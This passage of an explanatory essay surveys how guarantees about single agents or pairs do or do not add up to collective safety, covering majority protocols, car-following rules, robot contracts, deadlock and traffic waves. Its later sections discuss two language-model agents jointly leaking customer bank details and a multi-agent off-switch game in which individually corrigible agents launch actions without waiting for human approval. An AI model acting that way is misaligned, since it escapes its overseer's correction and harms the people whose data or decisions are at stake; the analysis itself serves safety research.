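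- Market-quality properties describe the whole market, such as its stability or the gap between buying and selling prices.
- Empirical regularities come from historical data. One is that the price change caused by a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as much.

Inverso and colleagues consider the core properties suitable for formal verification. The other properties also depend on how traders behave, and exhaustive checks of that behaviour quickly become too large. Three traders who each take four actions in a fixed order can interleave them in 34,650 ways, and four traders with five actions each in about 11.7 billion. Simulation remains the most common tool, but Inverso and colleagues criticise it for covering few of the possible orderings and choices. They suggest combining exhaustive checks of a small market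 with simulations of a larger one.

Researchers have already applied statistical model checking to simulated economies. Inverso and colleagues mention this work briefly and object that the existing tools are too rigid. A more basic difficulty is that sampling requires a probability for every choice a trader makes. If the modeller assumes that 5% of traders try sniping, the 99% confidence guarantee applies only to a market with that share, and does not cover the chance that more traders start sniping once they see that it is profitable.

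## How guarantees about single interactions add up

Mean-field equations and sampled runs both examine the group as a whole. For some systems, however, a proof about one interaction gives an exact answer to a question about the group, however many agents it has. The argument for local verification assumes that small interactions are easy enough to verify and that guarantees about them imply guarantees about the whole. These systems are the best support for both assumptions.

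### A number that no meeting can change

The robots that settle on the colour most of them start with are a good first case. All of them start active and meet in random pairs, and only four kinds of meeting change anything:

| Before the meeting | After the meeting | Change in active reds | Change in active blues |
|---|---|---|---|
| active red, active blue | passive red, passive blue | −1 | −1 |
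| active red, passive blue | active red, passive red | 0 | 0 |
| active blue, passive red | active blue, passive blue | 0 | 0 |
| passive red, passive blue | passive blue, passive blue | 0 | 0 |

*A time and space optimal stable population protocol solving exact majority* (2021) credits four-state protocols of this kind to Mertzios and colleagues and, independently, to Draief and Vojnović.

The last two columns agree in every row, so no meeting changes the number of active reds minus the number of active blues. Because a meeting can change only the two robots involved, these four subtractions are enough to check this for any number of robots.

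Here is a short run with three reds and two blues:

| Meeting | Active red | Active blue | Passive red | Passive blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| active red and active blue | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| passive red and passive blue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| active red and active blue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| active red and each passive blue in turn | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Active red robots outnumber active blue robots by one throughout, and red wins. An observer who only counted colours would expect blue to win, since three of the five robots are blue before the last row.

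The invariant rules out a stable blue victory here, but it doesn't show that the robots ever agree. To show that, Esparza uses ranking functions, which assign a non-negative whole number to each configuration of the group. Suppose the robots meet at random, and from every unfinished configuration the group can reach one with a lower number. A fixed number of robots has only finitely many configurations, so the chance of reaching a lower number always stays above some positive value. The group therefore finishes with probability 1.

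When red has the majority, the first ranking function is the number of active robots, which falls by two whenever an active red robot meets an active blue one. Once no active blue robots are left, the second ranking function is the number of passive blue robots, which the remaining active red robots can reduce to zero.

The proof for a blue majority or a tie needs an invariant with two parts: there are at least as many active blues as active reds, and at least one robot is blue. The first part is true at the start and every meeting preserves it, but it is also true of a group made up entirely of passive reds, which would stay red forever. The second part excludes that group, and every meeting preserves the two parts together.

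Esparza and his colleagues proved that every correct population protocol has a proof, made of such invariants and ranking functions, that an algorithm can check. Their tool Peregrine 2.0 searches for these proofs automatically and has found them for many published protocols, but it can only handle protocols with up to a few dozen states and a few thousand transitions. The theorem does not guarantee a short proof or a quick search, so verifying a protocol can still take an enormous amount of computation in the worst case.

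The same kind of argument works for more than two colours. In *Ranking Opinions with Few States in Population Protocols* (2026), each agent stores a pair of colours, and two agents that meet may exchange the second colours of their pairs. Exchanges don't change how many copies of each colour the group holds. Once they stop, only the most common colour is still paired with itself. For $k$ colours this takes $k^2$ states, or $k^3$ if every agent must also store the most common colour.

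None of this limits how long the robots take. *A population protocol for exact majority with $O(\log^{5/3} n)$ stabilization time* (2018) cites a bound for one four-state protocol in which the expected time grows at most in proportion to $(n \log n)/d$ when every agent can meet every other, where $d$ is the initial margin. Proving this bound required analysing the whole population.

### One car behind another

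Robots that change colour are convenient because they have only a few discrete states. Cars move continuously, and a mistake may not cause a crash until several seconds later.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as an alternative to statistical testing. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

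The simplest RSS rule concerns two cars in one lane. The rear car should keep at least this distance from the front car:

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ while it responds, and then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$. The front car never brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. If the formula gives a negative number, the required distance is zero.

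Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with $\rho = 1$ s, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². In the worst case, the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 56.25 metres. The rear car speeds up for a second, covering 31 metres and reaching 32 m/s, then brakes at 4 m/s² and stops after another 128 metres. The safe distance is therefore $31 + 128 - 56.25 = 102.75$ metres.

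Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. If the two cars ever have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

RSS also specifies what to do when the gap becomes too small. The rear car has the response time $\rho$ to react, and must then brake at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$ until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe.

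The proof that the rear car never hits the front car divides the journey into periods that each begin with a safe gap. No collision can happen while the gap is safe. Once it stops being safe, the formula guarantees enough room for the required response. That response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary rear car, which waits for a safe gap before it moves. The same reasoning then applies to the next period.

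### From two cars to a motorway

In a column of 100 cars there are 99 pairs of neighbours, and every car except the first and last belongs to two of them. A car in the middle that gets too close to the one ahead must brake by at least 4 m/s², but to protect the car behind, it must never brake harder than 8 m/s². Any braking between 4 and 8 m/s² meets both requirements, so the cars can follow the rules for all 99 pairs at once. The two-car proof then applies to each pair, and since cars that cannot overtake can hit only their neighbours, the whole column is safe.

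This works because the two-car proof assumes little about the front car. The front car may brake for an obstacle, for no reason, or because of a third car further ahead, as long as it doesn't reverse or brake harder than 8 m/s². The proof therefore already covers anything the rest of the column might cause the front car to do.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a small change to the rules that would spoil this, in which the front car must also speed up a little when another car approaches fast from behind. A car in the middle might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead. Each pair's rule would still be sensible in isolation, but engineers would have to analyse all the cars together. Under the actual rules, a car calculates the highest acceleration it is allowed with respect to each of the other cars and stays within the lowest of these limits.

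Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the proof to roads with several parallel lanes, again by considering each pair of cars. They add separate definitions and right-of-way rules for places where roads merge or cross, because the basic rules can conflict there. A car's duty towards one vehicle may require it to follow one route, while its duty towards another requires it to keep to the centre of a different route.

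The guarantee also depends on the numbers everyone assumes. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 45 metres, and the rear car needs a gap of 114 metres instead of 103. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would need 159 metres. Larger gaps protect against more surprises but leave less room for traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the values.

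Six years earlier, Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved a similar result in a formal logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous movement. Their condition for letting a car accelerate is algebraically the same as the RSS formula and gives 102.75 metres for the same numbers. Their invariant is weaker, requiring only enough room to avoid a crash if both cars brake immediately, which is 56.25 metres at 30 m/s. When the gap is between these two distances, the rear car has to brake.

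They built up the proof in four steps:

1. Two cars in one lane never collide. Loos and colleagues proved this step with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for such systems.
2. Any number of cars in one lane never collide, and each stays safely behind every car ahead of it.
3. The same holds when cars may appear in the lane or disappear from it, provided each new car has a safe gap in front and behind.
4. The same holds for any number of lanes, because a lane change is an appearance in one lane and a disappearance from another.

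Only the first step depends on how a car chooses its acceleration, so a manufacturer that changes the controller has to redo only the two-car proof. This is close to what supporters of local verification want, which is to do the laborious work for one interaction and reuse the argument that extends the result to the motorway.

The second step addresses a danger that a test of two cars could miss. When the first car in a tightly packed column brakes, the others react one after another, and in some models the delays add up until a car crashes. Here each car leaves enough room for its own delay, so the delays of the cars ahead don't matter.

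Loos and colleagues let a car change lanes only where the gap is already safe. They avoided a rule in which the merging car asks the car ahead of the gap to speed up and the car behind it to slow down. Under that rule, if two cars merge at once, one in front of a third car and one behind it, the third may get both requests.

The model has straight lanes and cars with no length, although length is easy to add. Every car gets accurate information about the car ahead within a fixed time, and its chosen acceleration takes effect immediately. Loos and colleagues left inaccurate sensors and curved lanes for future work. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formally verified RSS rules for two cars travelling in the same direction or towards each other.

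### Contracts between agents

The cars' rules are an example of a contract, which states what a component assumes of its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Write $\langle A \rangle\, M\, \langle G \rangle$ if component $M$ guarantees $G$ whenever its surroundings satisfy $A$. In its simplest form, the assume-guarantee rule is

$$\frac{\langle A \rangle\, M_1\, \langle G_1 \rangle \qquad \langle G_1 \rangle\, M_2\, \langle G_2 \rangle}{\langle A \rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle G_2 \rangle}$$

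where $M_1 \parallel M_2$ means the two components running together. An engineer proves the two statements above the line separately, and the one below the line follows. The guarantee of the first component has to match the assumption of the second.

In the column, each car assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s². It guarantees that it won't hit that car or brake harder than 8 m/s² itself. The car behind assumes this braking limit, so the rule applies to each car in turn down the column.

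The contracts generally must not depend on each other in a circle. If two robots in a doorway are each contracted to step back once the other has done so, both can stand still for ever without violating their contracts. Circular contracts can still be sound if each guarantee relies only on what the other agents did earlier, because the proof can then proceed step by step through time.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, apply this idea to two robots in a collapsed building. One searches for a trapped person, and the other lifts rubble. The argument has three parts:

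1. If the searcher believes it has found the person, it eventually sends the lifter a message with the location.
2. Every message that the searcher sends eventually reaches the lifter.
3. If the lifter receives such a message, it eventually believes that the person is free.

Together, these parts imply that if the searcher believes it has found the person, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free. A model checker verified the first and third, each on one robot's program. The second is an assumption about the radio link, and anyone who uses the result has to justify it separately.

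To check one robot without including the other, Dennis and colleagues had the model checker supply every combination of sensor readings and messages that they had identified as possible inputs. They then combined the results by logical deduction, which they say can be done by hand or with an automated prover.

The conclusion is about what the robots believe, which can be wrong. To prove that the searching robot actually finds the person, Dennis and colleagues also assumed that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays in one place. Without the last assumption, the proof fails because the person might keep moving to squares the robot has just left.

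They also tried a lifter that keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. The third part can then no longer be proved from the program alone, because the sensors might never report that it is clear. The model checker could show only that the lifter eventually intends to free the person, or already believes that the person is free. The result holds again if they also assume that once the lifter intends to free the person, it eventually believes the rubble is clear.

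### Checking one agent against any surroundings

The same method found faults in more realistic software. Dennis and colleagues applied it to four satellites that fly in formation and a separate leader program that assigns their positions. They had already tested the programs in simulation and on laboratory hardware, but model checking found cases that the tests had missed, such as a repaired thruster breaking again. They added code to handle these cases.

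Dennis and colleagues showed that the leader eventually believes the formation is complete, assuming that each satellite, or follower, eventually reports that it is in position. This check covered 1,381 states and took 18 minutes. In a separate check, they showed that the follower in the middle of the line eventually sends its report, assuming that its movements succeed. That check covered 472 states and took about three and a half minutes. If messages arrive and the other followers pass similar checks, the followers' guarantees supply what the leader's check assumes. This avoids the need to build a joint model of the leader and the four satellites, which could have around $7 \times 10^{13}$ states if the separate counts multiplied.

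Leaving the surroundings open means that the model checker examines inputs that may never occur together, such as a report that a driver is braking and accelerating at once. Checking this case may be useful, since a faulty sensor could send such a report, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With possible failures in all three thrusters, checking one property of a single satellite took almost 80 minutes and covered 16,609 states. To check a stronger property, Dennis and colleagues had to restrict failures to one thruster. The satellite checks also exclude corrupted messages and malicious agents.

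Their last example connects this method to the cars. Loos and colleagues proved that cars which accelerate only when the gap is safe don't collide. Dennis and colleagues wrote a more elaborate driving agent, with goals such as reaching the speed limit, and verified that it accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe, so they did not need to repeat the physics. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) takes a similar approach to cars controlled by neural networks.

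The weak point is the word "safe", which both proofs use. Dennis and colleagues assume that another part of the software correctly calculates which gaps are safe. If that part ignored the reaction time, it would approve a gap of just over 56 metres at 30 m/s instead of requiring 103 metres. The agent would still pass its check and the theorem about the motorway would still be true, but the theorem would not apply to these cars.

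### When guarantees are only probable

Contracts are harder to write for language-model agents because the same instruction can produce different plans. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a May 2026 position paper by Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, proposes contracts that hold with a stated probability. It describes three successive checks on a single agent. The first compares the agent's plan with the user's instructions and the relevant policies. The second determines whether the agent is approved to act under current conditions. The third controls its movements. Each check's guarantee is the next one's assumption.

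They illustrate the arithmetic with a care robot whose checks succeed with probability 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of a real robot. The failure probabilities are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, and the chance that at least one check fails cannot exceed their sum, 0.23. All three therefore succeed with probability at least 0.77. This calculation, known as the union bound, requires no knowledge of how the failures are related:

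$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \le q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the $i$th guarantee fails.

The bound is useful for three checks but can become useless for a large group. If 1,000 interactions each fail with probability 0.001, the bound is $1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1$. Every probability is at most 1, so this says nothing about the group. The true figure depends on how the failures are related:

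| Relation between the 1,000 failures | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|
| They always happen together | 0.001 |
| They are independent | 0.632 |
| No two ever happen in the same run | 1 |

All three groups would look identical to an engineer who measured only how often single interactions fail.

One remedy is to make each interaction more reliable. If each one fails with probability 0.00001, the bound for 1,000 interactions falls to 1%. Demonstrating that level of reliability with 99% confidence takes about 460,000 independent trials without a failure. Running that many trials may be feasible for a short exchange between two agents, but the trials must resemble the conditions the agents will meet in the group. Bensalem and colleagues add that the steps of a language-model agent are not independent trials, because each step depends on the text before it.

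Another remedy is to use more information about how the guarantees are related. The probability that all of them hold is exactly

$$P(G_1) \times P(G_2 \mid G_1) \times P(G_3 \mid G_1, G_2) \times \cdots,$$

where each factor after the first is the probability that a guarantee holds given that the earlier ones did. In the care-robot example, a plan that passes the first check may be easier for the later ones. Bensalem and colleagues suppose that the later probabilities rise to 0.94 and 0.96, which gives $0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 = 0.857$. Treating the original probabilities as independent would give 0.787.

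Using this exact formula for a large group gives up most of the advantage of local verification. The thousandth factor is the probability that one interaction succeeds after 999 others have. Testing two agents in isolation cannot measure that probability, so verifiers must observe the group or justify an assumption about how failures spread.

Failures are especially doubtful to be independent when the agents are copies of one language model, because a single misleading input might affect all of them. When failures are shared rather than independent, but just as frequent, a run is less likely to have any failure and more likely to have everything fail at once. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different models for different checks, but note that models trained on similar data may still fail together. They cover only single agents and leave the extension to several agents open.

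### What the successful proofs have in common

Exact guarantees avoid this problem because a failure probability of zero stays zero however many interactions the group has. The majority rule preserves its difference at every meeting, and a car that obeys the distance rule never hits the car ahead. Bortolussi and colleagues were right to treat combining true-or-false results as the easier case.

The successful proofs also allow for what other agents might do. The front car can do anything within its limits, and the lifter can receive any message on its list of inputs. This makes the proofs much stronger than a check of two agents with no others present. When two hospital robots share a lift and hand the key directly to each other, neither waits for ever, but a third robot can. A check of those two robots would have exposed this danger if it had allowed unseen robots to take part in the handovers.

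In each case, the collective property also has a form that lets it be proved from single interactions. A lane is free of collisions if no car collides with its neighbour. The majority result relies on a total that each meeting preserves, and the rescue succeeds through a chain of events. Other properties of the same systems don't have such a form. For example, the collision theorem cannot show that traffic keeps moving, because it also holds for a lane of permanently parked cars.

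Most of these systems work partly because their designers chose rules that would combine. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected duties that could pull a car in opposite directions, and Loos and colleagues avoided rules for merging that had the same flaw. The satellite programs are a partial exception, because their developers did not originally write them for verification. But the software already listed everything that could reach each agent's decision-making program, so researchers could check one agent at a time.

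Somebody also has to find the statement that connects the interactions to the group. The idea of subtracting active blues from active reds comes from thinking about the whole population, not from looking at one meeting between two robots. Four small checks are enough only once that statement is found. Tools such as Peregrine can find the connecting statements for small protocols, but people had to supply them for cars and rescue robots.

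## Where guarantees about single agents and pairs fail to add up

Proofs about neighbouring cars can rule out every crash in a lane, but many collective properties cannot be split into statements about neighbours. Two agents may together have a dangerous ability that neither has alone. Agents may also accept being switched off when alone but resist it when other agents are present, wait for each other forever, or form a traffic jam even though each drives safely. All these cases count against the premise that local guarantees imply collective ones, but some count less because checking two agents in contact would catch them.

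### Abilities that combine

Suppose a company runs two language-model agents. One can read customers' bank details but cannot send anything outside the company. The other can email anyone but cannot open customer files. Neither can leak the bank details alone, but together they can if the first can pass text to the second.

Spera (2026) proves a theorem about such cases in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. A rule $S \to v$ means that anyone who has every capability in the set $S$ can also obtain capability $v$. The closure of a set $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is everything obtainable from $A$ by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

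The smallest counterexample has three capabilities and one rule. Let $u_1$ be reading the bank details, $u_2$ sending email and $f$ the forbidden leak, with the rule $\{u_1, u_2\} \to f$. Then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}.$$

Both agents are safe, but their combination is not.

Engineers often draw dependencies as a graph, in which an arrow from $u$ to $v$ means that having $u$ is enough to get $v$. No such graph on these three capabilities can represent the example. If the two agents together can reach $f$, some path of arrows leads to $f$ from either $u_1$ or $u_2$. The agent with that starting capability could then follow the path by itself, but in the example neither agent can reach $f$ alone. In any such graph, combining safe agents is safe. Adding a node for "has both $u_1$ and $u_2$" lets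 the graph represent the example, but somebody has to know that the combination matters before adding it.

Spera calls the counterexample intentionally minimal. He acknowledges that the effect has long been known in logic, Petri nets and computer security, where attackers combine harmless permissions to gain a forbidden one.

Checking the two office agents together would expose the leak, but checking pairs can miss rules with more than two prerequisites. In Spera's example of a trip-booking system, finding the best price requires the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search. If three agents have one of these each, only all three together can find the best price. If the result were forbidden, an engineer who checked every agent and every pair would still approve the group. In general, checking every group of fewer than $k$ agents can still miss a rule with $k$ prerequisites.

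The best reply is that the whole group is easy to check if the rules are known. An engineer pools the capabilities of all the agents and computes one closure:

1. Give each rule a counter that starts at its number of prerequisites.
2. Take each capability that the group has and subtract one from the counter of every rule that needs it.
3. When a counter reaches zero, add that rule's result to the group's capabilities, and continue until nothing new appears.

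With $n$ capabilities and $m$ rules that have at most $k$ prerequisites each, this takes a number of steps proportional to $n + mk$. For 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules with up to five prerequisites each, $n + mk$ is 51,000. The theorem rules out checking components one by one, but it doesn't make the collective property hard to verify.

The check can even stay local if it allows for capabilities that other agents might supply. The agent that reads bank details passes when tested alone, but fails when the test assumes that other agents may supply any capability. The engineer then learns that the agent is safe only if no agent it can reach can send email. This condition is the assumption in the agent's contract, and the other agents have to guarantee it.

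Spera also proposes listing in advance every minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if it loses any one member. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a set on the list. The list can be extremely long. If a forbidden capability has 20 prerequisites, and each has its own pair of capabilities, either of which can supply it, those 40 capabilities alone produce $2^{20}$, or more than a million, minimal unsafe sets. Spera states that testing whether a single set belongs on the list is coNP-complete, which would make the test infeasible for some large systems. This appears to be a mistake, because one can test a set quickly by computing its closure and the closure of each subset formed by removing one member.

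A more serious difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of what a language-model agent can do with two tools that it couldn't do with one. Spera looked for joint dependencies in 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks and found them in 42.6%. The figure is provisional because an automatic rule identified many of the dependencies and the same pipeline processed both benchmarks. It also includes ordinary dependencies between tools, most of which have nothing to do with harm. Still, it suggests that joint dependencies are too common to dismiss.

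### Agents that would each accept shutdown

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a simple reason why an agent might be corrigible. The agent is considering an action but is uncertain of its value to a human, $u$. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or wait for the human to either approve the action or switch the agent off. If the human always decides correctly, the expected value of waiting is $E[\max(u, 0)]$. This is never less than $E[u]$, the expected value of acting at once, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

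Real people make mistakes. The model therefore has the human approve the action with probability

$$\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta} + 1},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out when an agent still waits. If its belief about $u$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it waits exactly when $|\mu| \le \sigma^2/2\beta$. With $\sigma = \beta = 1$, for example, it waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough in its own judgement to act or switch off without asking.

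In the multi-agent version, the agents choose at the same time. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others have switched themselves off. The group is corrigible if two conditions hold. First, everyone waiting must be an equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by changing its choice alone. Second, in every equilibrium, each agent must find waiting at least as good as its other options.

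Their main example is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent. A marketing manager can stop a campaign, but an agent that acts launches its campaign regardless. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the result is worth $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1, and $\beta = 1$. The table gives the value that each agent expects, with agent 1 first:

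| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 switches off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. Agent 2 does the same if agent 1 switches off. Both agents are individually corrigible, but only by a margin of 0.01.

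If both agents are waiting, Agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Both launching is the only equilibrium in the table, although both agents expected far more from waiting together. Acting first prevents the manager from running only the other agent's campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money.

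The result depends on how the actions' values combine. If running both campaigns were worth $u_1 + u_2$, the other agent's choice would add the same expected amount to each of an agent's options, so it would not affect which option is best. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this additive case, individual corrigibility is enough for group corrigibility, for any number of agents.

For other combinations, they give a test for the case in which the other agent acts. Write $f(u_1, u_2)$ for the value when both act. What matters to agent 1 is the difference that its own action makes:

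$$z = f(u_1, u_2) - u_2.$$

Agent 1 waits exactly when its belief about $z$ passes the single-agent test. In the advertising example, $z = 0.4(u_1 - u_2)$ has mean 0.384 and, if the two values are independent, variance 0.32. The mean exceeds the limit of $0.32/2 = 0.16$, so agent 1 acts.

Agrawal and colleagues describe the additive case as knife-edge, because small departures from it can break the guarantee. How much a departure matters depends on how close the agents are to the thresholds for waiting. In the additive case, an agent waits while the other acts if it expects its own action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. If running both campaigns is worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, that range shifts to between −0.65 and 0.35. An agent that expects 0.4 then stops waiting, but one that expects 0.2 still waits.

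Two features of the example limit what it proves. First, the manager is unreliable, which is why the first agent to act without waiting does so. If the manager always picked the best available option, waiting would never be worse than acting, whatever the agents believed and however the values combined. Second, the agents can launch campaigns without approval. If the company's software blocks any launch the manager hasn't approved, and the agents can't get round it, their incentive to act first no longer matters.

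A reliable overseer would not solve every version of the problem. In an earlier draft, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyberthreat. If both systems wait for human guidance, each country gets 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waits gets 2. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting, because a system that expects the other to act does better by acting too. This illustration, which is outside their formal model, shows how conflicting interests can have the same effect as an unreliable human.

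The formal model assumes that agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, have fixed beliefs and answer to one person. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that it might help to let one agent commit to waiting before the others choose, or to penalise each agent for the harm it does to others. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop had already found, in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), that designers can induce corrigibility in some special cases by choosing what the agents believe about the game and about the human's rationality. In all these models, an engineer can find the problem by studying just two agents together. The examples are therefore strong evidence against testing agents singly, but only weakly count against testing interactions.

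### Promises that wait for each other

If two agents each promise to act once the other has acted, both can wait forever without breaking their promises, like the two robots in a doorway. Circular promises cause less trouble for safety properties. Suppose each of two agents promises not to overspend as long as the other has not overspent earlier. Whoever overspent first would break this promise, so if both agents keep their promises, neither ever overspends. This argument requires a first moment at which something goes wrong. Endless waiting has no such moment, because at every step the agents might still act later.

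Testing agents in pairs can miss circular waits among three or more agents. Suppose A waits for B, B waits for C, and C waits for A. If an engineer tests any two of them and supplies the third one's action by hand, both finish. But when all three run together without the engineer's help, they wait forever.

Circles are easy to find when the designer knows which agents wait for which. If an arrow is drawn from each agent to every agent it waits for, a standard algorithm can find any circle in time proportional to the total number of agents and arrows. If the arrows change while the system runs, as when agents compete for shared tools, a local rule can prevent circles. Each tool gets a different number, and an agent may request a tool only if its number is higher than that of every tool the agent already holds. In a circle, each agent would want a tool held by the next agent, which would itself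 want a tool with a higher number. The numbers of the wanted tools would therefore keep rising around the circle until the first agent's wanted tool needed a number higher than its own, which is impossible.

The numbering rule works for any number of agents, but it prevents only deadlock. It would not help the third robot at the lift, which waits for ever while the other two keep moving, because there is no circle of blocked robots to prevent. To ensure that every agent gets its turn, the system also needs a rule such as serving requests in order of arrival, and a guarantee that no agent keeps a tool for ever.

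### Robots too careful to arrive

Robots can also block one another without waiting for any message. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analyse robots that each head for a goal while keeping at least a distance $D_s$ from every other robot. For two robots at a distance $D$ from each other, let $h = D^2 - D_s^2$. The pair is safe while $h \ge 0$. The collision-avoidance rule requires

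$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant, so the robots may approach quickly when they are far apart but must slow down as $h$ nears zero. The two robots share this limit equally. Each robot then chooses the velocity closest to the one its goal calls for, among those that obey the limits for all the other robots.

A robot that stands still obeys every collision-avoidance limit at once, so it can always comply, however many others surround it. The proof that no pair collides therefore extends to the whole group. But because robots can comply without moving, the proof cannot show that any of them reaches its destination.

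Grover and colleagues prove that sometimes none does. If two robots face each other on a line, and each robot's goal is on that line behind the other robot, they approach until both limits take effect, after which $h$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\gamma t}$. If $D_s$ is 1 metre, $\gamma$ is 1 per second and the limits take effect when the robots are 3 metres apart, then five seconds later they are 1.03 metres apart and have almost stopped. To pass each other they would have to move sideways, but each robot steers only along the line towards its goal. Making one robot pursue its goal more aggressively than the other doesn't help.

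Three robots also deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle with their goals directly across it. When Grover and colleagues ran this kind of controller on three small Khepera robots, they stalled and somebody had to intervene. The number of arrangements in which robots can deadlock grows combinatorially with the size of the group, so a few tests cover only a small part of them.

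Deadlock is recognisable, however, because a stuck robot has stopped short of its goal and at least one other robot is exactly $D_s$ away from it. Grover and colleagues used such facts to design a decentralised procedure that provably gets the robots out of deadlock and to their goals without a collision, and demonstrated it with two and three robots. Random nudges are simpler and often work, but they don't guarantee that the robots won't get stuck again. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds a function that indicates when robots need help with a deadlock. These remedies suggest that local rules can secure progress as well as safety, but the designer has to prove progress separately, and those proofs so far cover less than the proofs of safety.

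### Traffic jams without an obstacle

Traffic may still flow badly when every car stays safe and keeps making progress. In 2008, the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and his colleagues put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round and asked the drivers to go steadily at 30 km/h. Each car had about 10.5 metres of road, including its own length. *An accident?* (2008), a news release from the Institute of Physics, describes how traffic flowed freely at first. Then the effect of one driver's change of speed travelled round the track and brought cars briefly to a standstill, although the track had no bottleneck.

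The same group later varied the number of cars on a 314-metre indoor circuit. In Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars. With 28 to 30 cars, both free flow and jams appeared at the same density, and with 32 to 34 the traffic jammed. In one session with 30 cars, the jam moved backwards round the circuit at about 20 km/h. A test with 25 cars would not have revealed the jams that could form with 28, even with the same drivers. The results also depended on how people drove. On the first of the two days, when the drivers were extremely cautious, their speeds did not become more uneven as the number of cars rose.

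Waves like these grow when each driver brakes a little harder than the driver in front. If every follower multiplies a change of speed by $a$, the tenth follower's change is $a^{10}$ times the original. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass down it.

This suggests a reply to the traffic example: an engineer can test a pair of cars for the right property. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, did this for seven models of car from 2018, each driving behind a lead car with its cruise control on. They fitted the following equation to the data, with an added delay for the sensors:

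$$\frac{dv}{dt} = k_1(s - \eta - Tv) + k_2(v_{\text{lead}} - v).$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_{\text{lead}}$ is the speed of the car ahead, and $s$ is the gap between them. The target gap is the standstill gap $\eta$ plus the distance the car travels in $T$ seconds at speed $v$. The gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the car responds to errors in the gap and to differences in speed, respectively.

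All seven systems were string unstable. Gunter and colleagues confirmed this for one model by having seven identical cars follow a leader. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, the last car slowed by 25 mph and its cruise control switched itself off. The slowdown grew by an average of about 23% per car. At that rate, the first follower would slow by 7.4 mph, which would look harmless to an engineer who didn't know that any growth is a problem.

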